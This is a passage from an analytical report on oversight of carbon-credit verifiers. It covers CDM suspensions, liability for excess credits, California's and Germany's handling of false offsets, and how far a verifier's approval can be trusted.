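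Inspectors were also unlikely to find evidence of pressure, even if it was common. A developer doesn't need to put a threat in writing, and a verifier that wants to please a client can leave its doubts out of the file. The team caught TÜV SÜD because the firm had withdrawn projects and its concerns were evident. A firm that approved the same projects without recording any concerns might have passed the inspection.

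Punishing a verifier for the doubts recorded in its files may lead other verifiers to record fewer doubts. A regulator can reduce this risk by having a second verifier, not chosen by the client, reassess a random sample of projects. On additionality, the second verifier could only offer another opinion, but the regulator could still identify a firm whose opinions were regularly more favourable than the second verifier's, whatever the firm's files contained.

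### What a suspended verifier could still do

The Board let suspended verifiers continue much of their work. The terms were nearly identical in all four cases, except that KEMCO's restrictions applied only to the 12 suspended sectors.

| Still allowed | Not allowed during the suspension |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about requests already with the Board | Submit new requests to register projects |
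| Respond when the Board reviewed a project | Submit new requests to issue credits |
| Send documents that the Board had asked for in a review | Publish project designs for public comment |
| Continue validation and verification under existing contracts, apart from the barred steps | Publish monitoring reports |
| | Request renewals of crediting periods or changes to monitoring plans |

From September 2009, the list of barred steps also included requests to deviate from the rules and notices of changes to a project's design.

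Suspension therefore only postponed much of the work. A suspended verifier could still visit a site, check the data and draft its report, then submit everything when the Board reinstated the verifier. Jobs were harder to move forward if their design or monitoring report hadn't been published. Eco-Business reported that TÜV SÜD and KEMCO couldn't take on new validations or verifications.

Reports on the effects of suspensions differed. Holliday, in *DNV suspension hits CER issuance pipeline*, expected DNV's suspension to cause further delays in issuing credits. SWZ Maritime later reported that only a limited number of DNV's projects had been delayed, because work on them had continued, but its account was favourable to DNV and didn't give a number. After the 2010 suspensions, Eco-Business quoted an analyst, Alessandro Vitelli, who expected little immediate effect on prices. The Board had such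 a backlog of requests that it could issue credits from other verifiers' projects instead, which reassured buyers but didn't help the developers whose projects were waiting.

### How a short suspension weakens deterrence

The earlier threshold of 1/n, for a verifier with n equal clients, applies when exposure destroys the whole business. If exposure costs only a share s of the business, approving a false claim pays when the chance of exposure, p, is low enough that

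p < 1/(s × n)

If a suspension would cost a verifier with 40 clients 5% of its business, the verifier gains by approving the claim unless its chance of being caught is above 1/(0.05 × 40), or 50%.

A loss of 5% of a verifier's value is a fairly high estimate for a CDM suspension. If the business is worth ten years' profit, stopping all work for six months, the full time the Board allowed for corrections, would cost 5%. Stopping for 11 weeks, the length of DNV's suspension, would cost about 2.1%. Refusing one of 40 clients would cost 2.5%, so approving that client's false claim would be more profitable even if an 11-week suspension were certain. DNV could also continue much of its work while suspended, which reduced its loss further.

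If suspension also drives away three of the 40 clients for good, the total loss rises from 5% to 12.5% of the business, and the threshold falls from 50% to 20%. SWZ Maritime reported that reinstatement also allowed DNV to resume work under two other carbon credit schemes, Joint Implementation and the Voluntary Carbon Standard. Losing access to several schemes at once makes a suspension more expensive, and a regulator can make this more likely by promptly telling other schemes about the suspension.

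The threat of losing accreditation adds to the deterrent. If exposure usually leads to a suspension costing 5% but carries a 10% chance of ending the business, the expected loss is 14.5% and the threshold falls to about 17%. After seeing all four firms return to work, the CDM's verifiers had little reason to think the chance of closure was that high.

A disorganised verifier may be suspended whether or not it approves false claims, so only the additional risk from approving one deters it, and the formula should use that risk as the chance of exposure. If poor records alone give the firm a 20% chance of suspension, and approving a false claim raises this to 22%, the relevant figure is two percentage points. The published findings suggest that this additional risk was small, since most of them could have applied to a verifier that had never approved a false claim.

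A regulator could therefore make suspensions much longer without deterring many false approvals. Longer suspensions would mainly encourage better record-keeping unless inspectors also checked whether the verifier's opinions were right.

### The harm to clients

A longer suspension would also harm developers more. When the Board suspended a verifier, the verifier's clients had to wait or pay another firm to take over, even if their own claims were accurate. The Kyoto Protocol countries had asked the Board to find ways of protecting those clients' projects.

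In September 2009, the CDM Accreditation Panel concluded that suspending verifiers would inevitably cause some harm, and noted that developers knew a verifier could be suspended. But it also criticised the Board for setting the terms of each suspension separately, and recommended clear criteria for imposing a suspension, setting its terms and lifting it.

It recommended suspending only a particular office or type of work where possible. This would suit a case where one regional office had unqualified staff. It would work less well when the problem is pressure from clients, because the manager who wants to keep a client may work at headquarters while the weak report comes from a regional office.

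The panel also considered requiring contracts between developers and verifiers to specify who would bear the losses from a suspension, with insurance to cover them. Making the verifier compensate its clients would protect developers and strengthen deterrence. If compensation cost the verifier another 5% of its business, the threshold in the example would fall from 50% to 25%. Insurance would undo much of the added deterrence unless the insurer charged more to verifiers with poor records or required them to pay part of each claim.

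Besides proposing that the Board contract replacement verifiers, the panel wanted the Board to develop sanctions other than suspension and to publish information about verifiers' performance, so that developers could avoid firms at risk of suspension. This would give developers a reason to prefer verifiers that the Board trusted. But if the Board suspended firms mainly for poor paperwork, developers would look for a verifier that kept good records and was still lenient in its opinions.

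The CDM Executive Board took note of the panel's analysis at its next meeting. In June 2010, the panel still listed protecting projects from the effects of a suspension as unfinished work.

Suspending a verifier is also harder when there are few alternatives. In late 2008, some sectors had three accredited verifiers or fewer, and the panel said this had caused significant delays. By September 2009, the Board had accredited enough firms that the panel expected developers to have a choice even if one or two were suspended. This was probably too optimistic if one of the largest firms was suspended. SWZ Maritime reported in 2009 that DNV had validated close to half of all registered projects, and several small verifiers can't quickly replace a firm of that size. A verifier that large knows that a regulator so dependent on it has a strong reason to end its suspension early.

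### Monitoring verifiers between inspections

Because spot-checks depend on somebody noticing a problem first, the Board also tried to monitor verifiers continuously. In March 2009 it made every accredited verifier subject to performance monitoring, and in September it agreed on a framework for responding to their failures systematically. The *Forty-Ninth Meeting Report* (2009) shows that the Board asked the secretariat to propose categories of failure, thresholds for action and sanctions.

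Fixed thresholds would have made decisions more predictable. The Board had suspended DNV but not the Japan Consulting Institute, and outsiders couldn't easily tell how much the seriousness of their faults explained the difference. In July 2010, two other Korean verifiers failed performance assessments, and the Board ordered extra checks instead of suspending them. The CDM Accreditation Panel (2010) had begun writing guidance to help it treat similar cases alike.

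The framework needed enough data to distinguish a poor verifier from an unlucky one. In May 2010, the secretariat said there were still too few cases to assess verifiers' performance. If a typical verifier made a serious error in 10% of its submissions, about 26% of typical firms would, by chance, have errors in at least two of a sample of ten, giving them an apparent error rate at least twice their true one. With a hundred submissions per firm, almost none would have an error rate of 20% or more by chance.

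More data wouldn't necessarily help identify verifiers that were too lenient. If the data came from problems the Board noticed in submissions, a lenient opinion that the Board accepted would count as good performance. A strict verifier might even look worse, because the difficult questions it raised about a project would give the Board more to query.

The Board then tightened the system. In September 2010 it adopted a revised accreditation procedure and standard, according to the CDM Executive Board's *CDM EB 56 Press Highlights* (2010), and that November it adopted a separate procedure for performance monitoring. A later version of the UNFCCC's accreditation procedure contains criteria for suspending verifiers and withdrawing their accreditation. It also allows the Board to place a verifier under observation, which the Board had not done with the four firms.

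Inspections were still fairly infrequent. The CDM Executive Board's *Revision of the CDM accreditation procedure* describes a temporary rule that required at least one performance assessment of each verifier every 20 months. If a verifier handled 40 projects in that time and the assessment covered one of them at random, each project would have a 2.5% chance of being checked. Even if the assessors recognised every false approval they saw, that chance would only just reach the threshold for deterring a verifier that stood to lose its whole business, and it would be far too low to deter one that expected a suspension.

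### Verifiers under the Paris Agreement

The crediting mechanism under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement succeeds the CDM. UNFCCC's *Article 6.4 accreditation* gives the mechanism's Supervisory Body a role similar to the CDM Board's. The Supervisory Body decides on accreditation, and the procedure allows for placing verifiers under observation, suspending them and withdrawing their accreditation.

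A new accreditor doesn't by itself change who hires the verifier. The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism appears to keep the CDM's arrangement, in which developers choose and pay an accredited firm. A buyer would need to check its project rules to confirm this, because accreditation rules mainly govern which firms may do the work. If developers hire the verifiers, the Supervisory Body will have to deter false approvals through inspections and penalties, as the CDM's Board had to.

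Observation could make it easier to act against a verifier, because it needn't stop the firm's work or delay its clients' projects. A mild penalty that a regulator uses often can deter more than a severe one it seldom uses. Suppose that a false approval has a 10% chance of leading to a suspension that costs the verifier 5% of its business. The expected loss is 0.5%. If it instead has a 60% chance of leading to observation, which costs 1% of the business, the expected loss is 0.6%. But a verifier with 40 clients still loses 2.5% of its business by refusing one of them, so a false approval would be more profitable than a refusal under either penalty.

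## Making someone pay when a verified claim proves false

If a verifier's false approval gives a project 100,000 credits too many, suspending the verifier doesn't offset the emissions those credits were supposed to cover. Someone must still buy and cancel 100,000 valid credits. The rules can put that cost on the verifier, the buyer, or the project or firm that made the claim.

| Who bears the loss | Example | What that party has reason to check | Main weakness |
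|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The CDM's rule on excess credits | The claim itself | The loss can be many times the fee |
| Buyer | California's offset credits | The project, the seller and the contract | Small buyers can't inspect projects |
| Project or firm | Germany's upstream certificates | Its own figures | The money may be spent or out of reach |

### The CDM's replacement rule

The CDM put the cost on the verifier. Paragraph 22 of UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for a clean development mechanism*, the annex to decision 3/CMP.1, requires the verifier to "acquire and transfer" tonnes equal to the excess credits to a cancellation account. It has 30 days from the end of the review that found the excess, and it also pays for the review. But four things have to happen first:

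1. The Board suspends the verifier or withdraws its accreditation.
2. Significant deficiencies come to light in the verifier's report on a registered project.
3. The Board decides to appoint a different verifier to review the report.
4. The review shows that the project received too many credits.

The first condition severely limited the rule, because a verifier in good standing owed nothing, however wrong its report was. To recover credits from one bad approval, the Board had to suspend the firm, which also disrupted its other clients.

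All four verifiers that the Board suspended met the first condition. But in October 2010 the verifiers' association, the DOE/AIE Coordination Forum (2010), knew of no case in which the Board had applied paragraph 22. No later case appears to be public.

### What a liability of 33 fees does to the choice

Suppose a verifier charges $30,000 to check a project and approves 100,000 excess credits. At $10 each, replacing them costs $1 million, about 33 times the verifier's fee.

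Suppose also that the client brings in $6,000 of profit a year and would stay for ten years, so refusing its claim costs the verifier $60,000. With 40 such clients, the business is worth $2.4 million. If exposure leads only to a suspension that costs 5% of the business, or $120,000, the threshold is 50%, as before. Adding the duty to replace the credits raises the cost of exposure to $1.12 million and lowers the threshold to about 5.4%, far below what any suspension the Board imposed achieved.

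But careful verifiers make mistakes too. Suppose a verifier that does everything properly still has a 1% chance of missing an error this large, perhaps because the developer forged a document. If it is liable regardless of fault, its expected liability is $10,000 per job, which is more than its $6,000 profit. At its current fee, it would do better to turn the job down, and it would have to raise that fee by a third to earn what it did before.

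At the old fee, the verifier breaks even only if the chance of such an error is below 0.6%. A sound project in a country with poor records could carry a higher chance than that, even though its claim is true. If most projects do, the verifier has no reason to stay in the market.

Liability also stops deterring once it exceeds what the verifier can pay. A firm worth $2.4 million can't pay for three errors of $1 million each, and unless an insurer or parent company covers the shortfall, some of the credits won't be replaced.

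Capping liability at ten times the fee, or $300,000, would be a compromise. The threshold for approving a false claim would rise to about 14%, still far below 50%, and the careful verifier's expected cost would fall to $3,000, half its profit. Someone else would have to pay the remaining $700,000.

### The Board's attempt to write a procedure

In September 2010 the CDM's Executive Board asked for public comment on a draft procedure for correcting deficient reports and excess credits (IISD, 2010). The draft made verifiers strictly liable, so they would have to replace the excess credits even if they had done nothing wrong. CDM Watch, a campaign group that monitored the scheme, welcomed this. According to the trade association CMIA (2010), some Board members thought the CDM's founding rules required strict liability. Paragraph 22 of those rules supports their view because it doesn't mention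 fault, although it applies only if the verifier's report has a significant deficiency.

The verifiers objected strongly. The DOE/AIE Coordination Forum argued that their insurers had agreed to cover them on the understanding that someone would first have to prove negligence. Under the new rule, insurers probably wouldn't cover old reports, and might cover new ones only project by project, if at all. Verifiers would then avoid complex projects and clients that looked risky, which would particularly hurt poorer countries. Some would leave the market, since CDM work was a small part of most verifiers' business.

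They also complained that a verifier would pay for the review even if it was cleared, and that a developer who had lied would keep its credits while the verifier paid to replace them. Traders who learned that a large verifier was under review might also push up the price of the credits it needed to buy.

These warnings came from firms with money at stake, and the submission included no insurance quotes or premiums. But the gap between the fee and the exposure in the example above suggests that the worry about exits was reasonable.

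Their definition of negligence is harder to accept. They wanted liability only for "wilful neglect or misconduct", although elsewhere in the submission they described negligence as a lack of competence or due care, which is closer to its ordinary legal meaning. The difference matters for self-serving bias, because a verifier that sincerely convinces itself that a client's baseline is sound hasn't acted wilfully but may well have been careless.

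The forum's alternative was to require every verifier to carry insurance up to a fixed limit and to cover the rest from a reserve of credits, funded by a levy on all projects. This would keep the total number of credits accurate as long as the reserve lasted. A 2% levy, for example, could cover excess credits of up to about 2% of the total. However, the levy would not deter false claims, because honest and dishonest projects would contribute at the same rate.

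The Board concluded that the founding rules might have to change. IISD reported that the Board wanted governments to reconsider the requirements that suspension come first, that a second verifier do the review, and that the replacement take no more than 30 days. The forum had criticized the use of a second verifier because verifiers compete with each other, and a reviewer could put a rival out of business.

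By October 2012 the Board had a new draft, UNFCCC's *Recommendation of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2012), which gave the verifiers much of what they had asked for:

| | Draft of 2010 | Draft of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| When the verifier must replace credits | Whether or not it was at fault | Only after professional negligence or fraud |
| Who pays for the review | The verifier, even if cleared | The verifier, only if negligent or fraudulent |
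| Which reports it covers | Old and new, as the verifiers read it | Only those submitted from 2013, for three years each |

The new draft dropped the requirement for a prior suspension, replaced the second verifier with a team of experts, and allowed 90 days to replace the credits. It also allowed an independent review of the Board's decision.

It measured negligence against the accreditation standard and the care that professionals in good standing ordinarily exercise. The second part of that test is weak where clients choose their verifiers. If most verifiers accept generous baselines to keep clients, a lenient opinion counts as ordinary care.

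Requiring proof of negligence also weakens deterrence. If the Board could prove negligence in only one in five discovered false approvals, the expected liability in the example would fall from $1 million to $200,000, and the threshold would rise from 5.4% to about 19%.

Under the draft, outsiders such as campaign groups or local residents would have had to deposit $10,000 to file a complaint, which the secretariat would return only if the Board opened a review. An undisputed case would have taken about ten months from the complaint to the replacement of the credits if everyone used the time allowed. If a developer had deceived a careful verifier, nobody would have had to replace the excess credits.

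The procedure was due to start on 1 January 2013, but governments appear never to have adopted it. They had also begun a wider review of the CDM's founding rules, which they closed with decision 2/CMP.16, according to UNFCCC (2022). The CDM therefore seems to have had a liability rule throughout its active life but no working procedure for applying it.

### Making the buyer pay in California

California makes the buyer bear the loss for most kinds of project. Companies in its carbon market may cover a small share of their emissions with offset credits issued by CARB. Under the cap-and-trade regulation, CARB can later invalidate those credits if a report overstated the reductions by more than 5%, if the project broke environmental or health and safety rules, or if another scheme issued credits for the same reductions. A company that has already used the credits then has six months to replace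 them. For forest projects, the forest owner must replace them instead.

CARB normally has eight years to invalidate a credit, or three if a different verifier rechecks and confirms the reductions. It has been revising the carbon market's rules, so these periods may change.

In 2014 CARB investigated more than four million credits issued for destroying refrigerant gases at a plant in Arkansas, and invalidated fewer than 100,000 of them. It invalidated those credits because the plant had breached its environmental permit, not because the tonnage was wrong. A buyer in California therefore needs to check permits and inspection records as well as the verifier's opinion.

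Suppose a company holds 100,000 credits that have a 1% chance of being invalidated, and replacements would cost $30 each. Its expected loss is $30,000, so it could reasonably spend up to that much on a check that removed the risk. Unlike buyers in the voluntary market, it has a reason to prefer a strict verifier.

But buyers can pass the risk on to sellers, some of whom guarantee, for a higher price, to replace invalidated credits. A buyer with that guarantee mainly needs to know whether the seller will still be solvent in eight years. The second verification that shortens the window to three years may also add less assurance than a recheck commissioned by CARB itself, because whoever pays for it wants it to succeed.

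### Making the project pay

The party that made the claim is the obvious one to charge, because it received the money. In the example, the developer earned $1 million from the excess credits while the verifier earned $30,000. Under the EU ETS, an operator that underreported its emissions has to surrender the missing allowances, and the regulator can enforce this because the operator has a plant and a permit in the EU.

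Credit developers are harder to pursue. The DOE/AIE Coordination Forum pointed out that a developer may already have sold its credits and may declare bankruptcy, that a project's participants may blame each other, and that a court case in a developing country could take years. It therefore argued that the Board, not the verifiers, should recover the credits from developers, but the Board would have faced most of the same obstacles.

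UNFCCC slides on the draft procedure suggested a way to recover excess credits without going to court. If a developer had caused the excess by actions that the verifier couldn't reasonably have detected, the Board might issue the project fewer credits in future. A project that earns 50,000 credits a year could make up an excess of 100,000 in two years. This works only for projects that are still running, so it can't recover credits from projects that never existed, which may be the worst cases.

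### The German investigation into projects in China

Germany has recently had to deal with emission-reduction projects that may not have existed. It allowed fuel suppliers to meet part of their emissions quota with certificates for upstream emission reductions (UERs), which are cuts made before crude oil reaches the refinery, for example by capturing gas that an oil field would otherwise burn off. The German Environment Agency (UBA) approved projects based on verifiers' reports. A project's operator could then issue certificates up to the amount in the verification report.

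*Sogenannte Upstream Emission Reduction-Zertifikate* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024), the government's answer to questions from members of parliament, describes how the case began. In late August 2023 an anonymous informant told UBA about irregularities at one project. Satellite images showed that work there had started too early to qualify, and UBA deleted the certificates. By January 2024 UBA had received allegations about several more projects. The doubts concerned whether projects existed and whether verifiers could have visited the sites during China's COVID-19 lockdowns.

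Clean Energy Wire reported that UBA was examining 40 of the 69 projects it had approved in China and had filed a criminal complaint. The government closed the scheme to new applications from July 2024. That September, UBA refused to approve certificates for eight projects, worth about 215,000 tonnes.

Berlin prosecutors were investigating 17 managing directors or employees of verifiers on suspicion of "joint commercial fraud", Insurance Journal (2024) reported. According to UBA, they were suspected of deceiving its staff about whether projects existed or were eligible. This was an initial suspicion, which is enough to open an investigation in Germany but is not a charge. Investigators searched the offices of Verico SCE, Müller-BBM Cert and TÜV Rheinland's energy and environment company, according to a July 2024 report by the broadcaster ZDF that the members of parliament cited in their question.

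UBA's findings so far are about the projects. By November 2024 it considered 45 of them suspect. An agency report obtained by Bloomberg in 2026 showed that UBA had withdrawn certificates covering 2.1 million tonnes from 30 projects. newmoney's *Γερμανία*, a Greek account of Bloomberg's story, and Dagens PS's *Storbolag köpte klimatkrediter i Kina* both say the decisions on six projects are final and the other 24 cases remain open. They also report UBA's conclusion that a Chinese consultancy, Beijing Karbon, used deception to make the projects look legitimate.

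That conclusion could help the verifiers, who might argue that Beijing Karbon deceived them too. *ExxonMobil Hit as Germany Revokes 2.1 Million Carbon Credits From Chinese Projects* names the same three firms as having checked some of the projects, but includes no response from them. It also reports UBA's finding that remote checks, satellite images and document reviews often failed to reveal misuse. A verifier relying on such checks could have honestly missed a fake project, though it may have been careless to rely on them. UBA opened proceedings against three individual auditors in 2024 and said it would suspend them if it could establish they were unreliable.

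As of late 2026, no charges or convictions against the 17 people appear to be public, and no verifier appears to have paid for a withdrawn certificate. The German rules require the project operator to replace false certificates and bar it from transferring any others until it does. Operators had also lodged security deposits, but according to a separate government answer published by the Deutscher Bundestag, UBA had not yet drawn on any of them because no case had met the legal conditions.

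Some of the loss may therefore fall on the buyers. One was a Belgian unit of ExxonMobil, whose project claimed nearly 96,000 tonnes. At an estimated €44 a tonne, its certificates cost about €4.2 million. All 2.1 million tonnes would have cost about €92 million at that price. According to press accounts, companies that used the certificates must now make up the shortfall. But in 2024 the government told parliament that it would usually have to prove a company knew its certificates were unlawful before it could cancel any already counted towards the company's quota. If it can't prove that and the operators don't pay, the false reductions will stay in Germany's fuel accounts.

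## Judging how much a verifier's approval is worth

Anyone who may have to replace a false credit needs to know, before buying it, how strongly the verifier's approval supports the claim. An approval is evidence that a claim is sound only if verifiers approve sound claims more often than unsound ones. A verifier that approves everything may be right most of the time, but a buyer can't use its approval to distinguish sound claims from unsound ones.

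### How far an approval shifts the odds

Suppose developers submit claims for 1,000 credits, of which 200 are sound and 800 unsound. If verifiers approve all the sound ones and 98% of the unsound ones, buyers see 984 approved credits, of which 200 are sound. Approval raises the chance that a credit is sound from 20% to 20.3%.

If verifiers approved only 20% of the unsound credits, buyers would see 360 approved credits, and the same 200 sound ones would make up 56% of them. The general rule is:

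odds after approval = odds before × (share of sound claims approved ÷ share of unsound claims approved)

The odds start at 1 to 4. The lax verifiers multiply them by 1.02, and the strict ones by five.

| Sound before approval | Sound after approval by lax verifiers (98% of unsound claims pass) | Sound after approval by strict verifiers (20% pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.3% | 56% |
| 60% | 60.5% | 88% |
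| 90% | 90.2% | 98% |

Approval by a lax verifier adds almost nothing in any row. Buyers in the last row do well even with lax verifiers, but only because developers submitted good claims.

In the first row, strict verifiers refuse 640 of the 1,000 credits. Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that refusals on the scale the research calls for would probably put an auditor out of business. Where most claims are unsound, a verifier that depends on developers for work can't refuse enough of them to make its approval informative without risking its business.

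Outsiders seldom know how many submitted claims are unsound, or how often verifiers approve sound claims and unsound ones. But they can still learn from what later reviewers did with approved claims, and from who approved the claims that turned out to be false.

### Comparing verifiers with a later reviewer

The CDM's Executive Board made the final decision on every project that a verifier validated, so its decisions provide a check on the verifiers' opinions. WWF, the conservation group, commissioned the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, to turn those decisions into grades. Schneider and Mohr (2009), in *A rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)*, analysed 900 projects that verifiers had approved and sent to the Board between April 2007 and March 2009. They scored each project by how much trouble it had caused:

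| What the Board did | Score |
|---|---|
| Registered the project automatically | 1.0 |
| Queried it, then registered it without corrections | 0.9 |
| Registered it after one round of corrections or a full review | 0.6 |
| Registered it after a review and one round of corrections | 0.3 |
| Registered it after a review and two rounds of corrections | 0.0 |
| Rejected it | −1.0 |

A verifier's average score determined its grade. An A required at least 0.94, a D at least 0.61 and an E at least 0.50, and anything lower was an F. Schneider and Mohr graded only the five verifiers with at least 40 decided projects. They repeated the grading a year later with 915 projects.

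| Verifier | Projects, 2009 rating | Rejected | Score | 2009 grade | 2010 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV Nord | 49 | 2% | 0.66 | D | D |
| TÜV SÜD | 249 | 3% | 0.65 | D | E+ |
| DNV | 371 | 7% | 0.64 | F | E+ |
| SGS | 114 | 11% | 0.54 | E | E+ |
| BVC (Bureau Veritas) | 42 | 12% | 0.43 | F | F |

DNV received an automatic F in the 2009 rating because the Board had recently suspended it. Its score alone would have earned a D−. The 2010 rating no longer gave an automatic F for a recent suspension.

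No verifier did well in either rating. *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010) reports that the Board automatically registered only 36% of the projects verifiers had approved, down from 41% in the first rating. The Board rejected 7%, up from 6%, and most of the rest needed corrections. The two ratings share a year of data, so the second is only partly an independent confirmation of the first.

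The letter grades make the differences between firms look more reliable than they are. If each project is treated as an independent sample, the published figures give a 95% margin of error of about 0.18 for BVC's 2009 score and 0.10 for TÜV Nord's. BVC could plausibly have deserved an E, and TÜV Nord anything from an E to a C. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the Board often disagreed with verifiers in general, but a single grade is weak grounds for preferring one verifier over another.

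### What agreement with the Board leaves out

A verifier received a perfect score for any project the Board registered, even a non-additional one that the Board had failed to catch. The 7% rejection rate therefore probably understates the share of unsound approvals. If the Board caught only one in four unsound projects, about 28% of the verifiers' approvals would have been unsound.

Some rejections weren't the verifier's fault. The Board turned down 14 Chinese wind farms because their developers couldn't rule out that the price set for wind power had fallen in a way that reduced the incentive to invest. The Board suspected that credit revenue was replacing a subsidy. Verifiers had little guidance on how to treat such a case, and Schneider and Mohr acknowledged that the Board sometimes issued new guidance only after a verifier had submitted a project.

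The reasons for rejection show where approvals were weakest. In about 80% of rejections, the Board found that developers had failed to demonstrate additionality. In about 60%, it found that they hadn't adequately supported key figures in the investment analysis, the calculation meant to show that a project would be unprofitable without credits. A buyer should therefore put less weight on a verifier's opinion about additionality than on its check of a meter.

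The grades also don't match the results of the Board's inspections, which led it to suspend TÜV SÜD, DNV and SGS. BVC had the worst grade in both years but hadn't faced a spot-check, which Schneider and Mohr found astonishing. One explanation is that inspectors looked at staff records and procedures, while the grades reflect what happened to the projects, so a verifier could do badly on one and well on the other.

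The Board's own performance indicator was very lenient. It weighted each error from 1 to 5, with 5 for a serious mistake about additionality, and the secretariat would propose a spot-check only if a verifier's average reached 3.0 per project. A verifier could make one serious mistake about additionality in almost 60% of its projects without reaching that level, provided it made no other errors.

Schneider and Mohr considered counting how often each verifier refused a project, which would have been closer to measuring strictness, but they found no public data on refusals. Many weak projects were never formally refused because the developer withdrew them or left them pending. Some verifiers also screened out poor projects before starting work, so a careful firm might formally refuse very few. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) calls for disclosure of failed verifications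 and of repeat business between auditors and clients. For the figures to be comparable, verifiers would also need to disclose withdrawals and the clients they turned away.

A newer proposal would measure disagreement in credits. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality standards for carbon credits, convened a working group on verifier oversight. In ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026), the group recommends that registries track large gaps between the number of credits a verifier supports and the number the registry allows. If a verifier regularly supports 100,000 credits where the registry allows 80,000, it overstates the total by 25%. Like the CDM grades, this measure captures only the errors that the later reviewer finds.

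### Starting from claims known to be false

Another approach is to see who approved projects already known to have received too many credits. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, an editorial in *Science*, argued that buyers shouldn't rely on auditing to ensure that credits are real. For the longer report behind it, they examined 95 forest protection, rice cultivation and cookstove projects registered with Verra. Verra itself or peer-reviewed research had found serious overclaiming in each.

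These projects had undergone 305 audits, an average of about three each. Of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra, 21 had worked on at least one of the projects, according to replies to critics that REDD-Monitor reproduced in *Caveat emptor*. Giles and Coglianese asked whether one or two careless firms explained the scandals. Nearly two-thirds of the approved firms were involved, so that explanation fails, and removing a few bad auditors wouldn't have been enough.

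The same figure is weak evidence of how often auditors make mistakes. A firm that wrongly approves 2% of the claims it audits has an 87% chance of at least one false approval in 100 audits. Most busy firms would therefore appear in a collection of failures even if their error rates were low.

The sample also cannot show whether auditors distinguish good projects from bad ones. Giles and Coglianese selected projects that had already received too many credits, so auditors must have approved all of them. Measuring the value of approval would also require a set of sound projects and a record of the claims that auditors refused. Developers chose and paid all the auditors, so there was no comparison group paid in another way. The Gujarat experiment had such a group, which makes it much stronger evidence on the effect of payment.

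A registry could run a more informative test by giving verifiers a mixture of correct files and files with planted errors, without telling them which files were tests. The shares of correct and flawed files they approved would be the two numbers missing from the odds calculation. This would work for calculation errors and invented documents, but additionality would still be hard to test because nobody could be certain of the right answer.

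### How Verra and the auditors replied

Verra objected that Giles and Coglianese had chosen 95 known failures out of 2,485 registered projects, relied on other people's studies, and worked backwards from a conclusion. Giles and Coglianese answered that they had never presented the sample as representative. Verra also said that the projects with problems made up less than 4% of those validated. Researchers haven't tested all the other projects in the same way, so this figure doesn't show that the rest are sound.

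Verra also said that four auditors were responsible for most of the problem validations. This is compatible with 21 firms having been involved, since the other 17 could account for the rest. Telling whether the four were worse than average would require knowing their share of all similar validations. If they handled most forest, rice and cookstove projects, they would account for most of the failures even with an ordinary error rate.

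Verra blamed the cookstove projects' overclaiming on alleged fraud by the former chief executive of the developer, C-Quest Capital. Giles and Coglianese replied that the cause didn't matter, because auditors had approved credits that the projects hadn't earned. That is true for buyers, since a false approval is worth no more when the auditor was deceived. But the cause matters a great deal to a regulator deciding how to pay auditors, because assigning auditors at random won't help an honest one detect a skilled forgery.

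Verra asked who would pay for an audit if the developer didn't, and said that each project's cost had to be negotiated. The pool in Gujarat is one answer. Where costs vary, an authority could get a quote for each project and bill the developer.

Verra said an auditor's job was to check whether a project had credibly followed the rules, which use conservative criteria to manage uncertainty. Auditors still have considerable discretion. Giles told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. If 20 of them are figures that multiply together, and the auditor accepts each one 2% too high, the project receives 49% too many credits, even though someone reviewing the figures one by one might find nothing worth challenging.

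The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, which represents the auditors, accused Giles and Coglianese of selective sampling and oversimplified assumptions. It said that auditors check whether the rules were followed, and that the integrity of credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator", meaning the registry. According to REDD-Monitor, Giles and Coglianese replied that the association had also acknowledged "subjective bias" in auditors' work and had called the practical challenges of addressing it "unresolved".

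### Where the 80% figure comes from

Giles and Coglianese wrote that more than 80% of issued credits "might not reflect real emission reductions". The figure isn't from their 95 projects. It probably comes from a 2024 review in *Nature Communications* by Benedict Probst and colleagues, who combined studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that less than 16% of the credits issued to those projects represented real reductions.

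Those projects had received about a fifth of all credits issued by then, and they weren't a random sample of the market. Probst and colleagues found no statistically significant reductions from wind power or improved forest management, but estimated that 11% of cookstove credits were real, as were 68% of credits for destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas. A buyer should start from the figure for the relevant type of project, because applying 80% to every credit would be too harsh on some projects and too generous to others.

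Individual studies are also disputed. Verra rejects research by West and colleagues which, in Verra's summary, found that only 10% of its forest credits were real. Verra says its own technical review and the chief scientist of Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, found serious flaws in the research. Verra has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its criticisms may still be right.

The 80% figure describes credits that had already passed verification, whereas the example at the start of this section used it for claims before verification. If 80% of approved credits are unsound and verifiers let only 20% of unsound claims through, then more than 95% of the claims developers submitted must have been unsound. More plausibly, verifiers were approving most of the unsound claims they saw. In many cases they may have been correctly applying a generous methodology.

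The share of false credits also differs from the share of false projects. A forest project might have 40,000 valid credits out of 100,000, which a verifier's yes-or-no opinion can't show.

### Verra's scorecard and suspensions

In 2024 Verra began scoring its auditors, called validation and verification bodies (VVBs). Verra's staff review each audit before the registry issues credits, and sometimes watch auditors at work. Verra says the scores also reflect sanctions, cooperation with its investigations and feedback from accreditation bodies.

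Verra gives each auditor a private scorecard at least once a year. The public summary in Verra's *VVB Performance Monitoring Program (PMP)* so far covers reviews that closed in 2025. For each methodology, it shows how many requests an auditor submitted, what percentage Verra approved, and how many problems Verra's reviewers found on average.

A second view covers broad categories, such as land-based projects, and lists auditors as within or above a benchmark. Verra leaves out auditors that fell below the benchmark and those with no completed reviews that year, so a missing name could mean either. A buyer can often find out which by looking up the auditor under individual methodologies. If the auditor has submissions there but is missing from the matching category, it probably fell below the benchmark.

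Even a complete list wouldn't show that all the auditors had become more lenient if Verra's reviewers didn't object, because Verra calculates the benchmark from the auditors' combined results. A high approval rate, like a good CDM grade, shows only that an auditor agrees with the reviewer.

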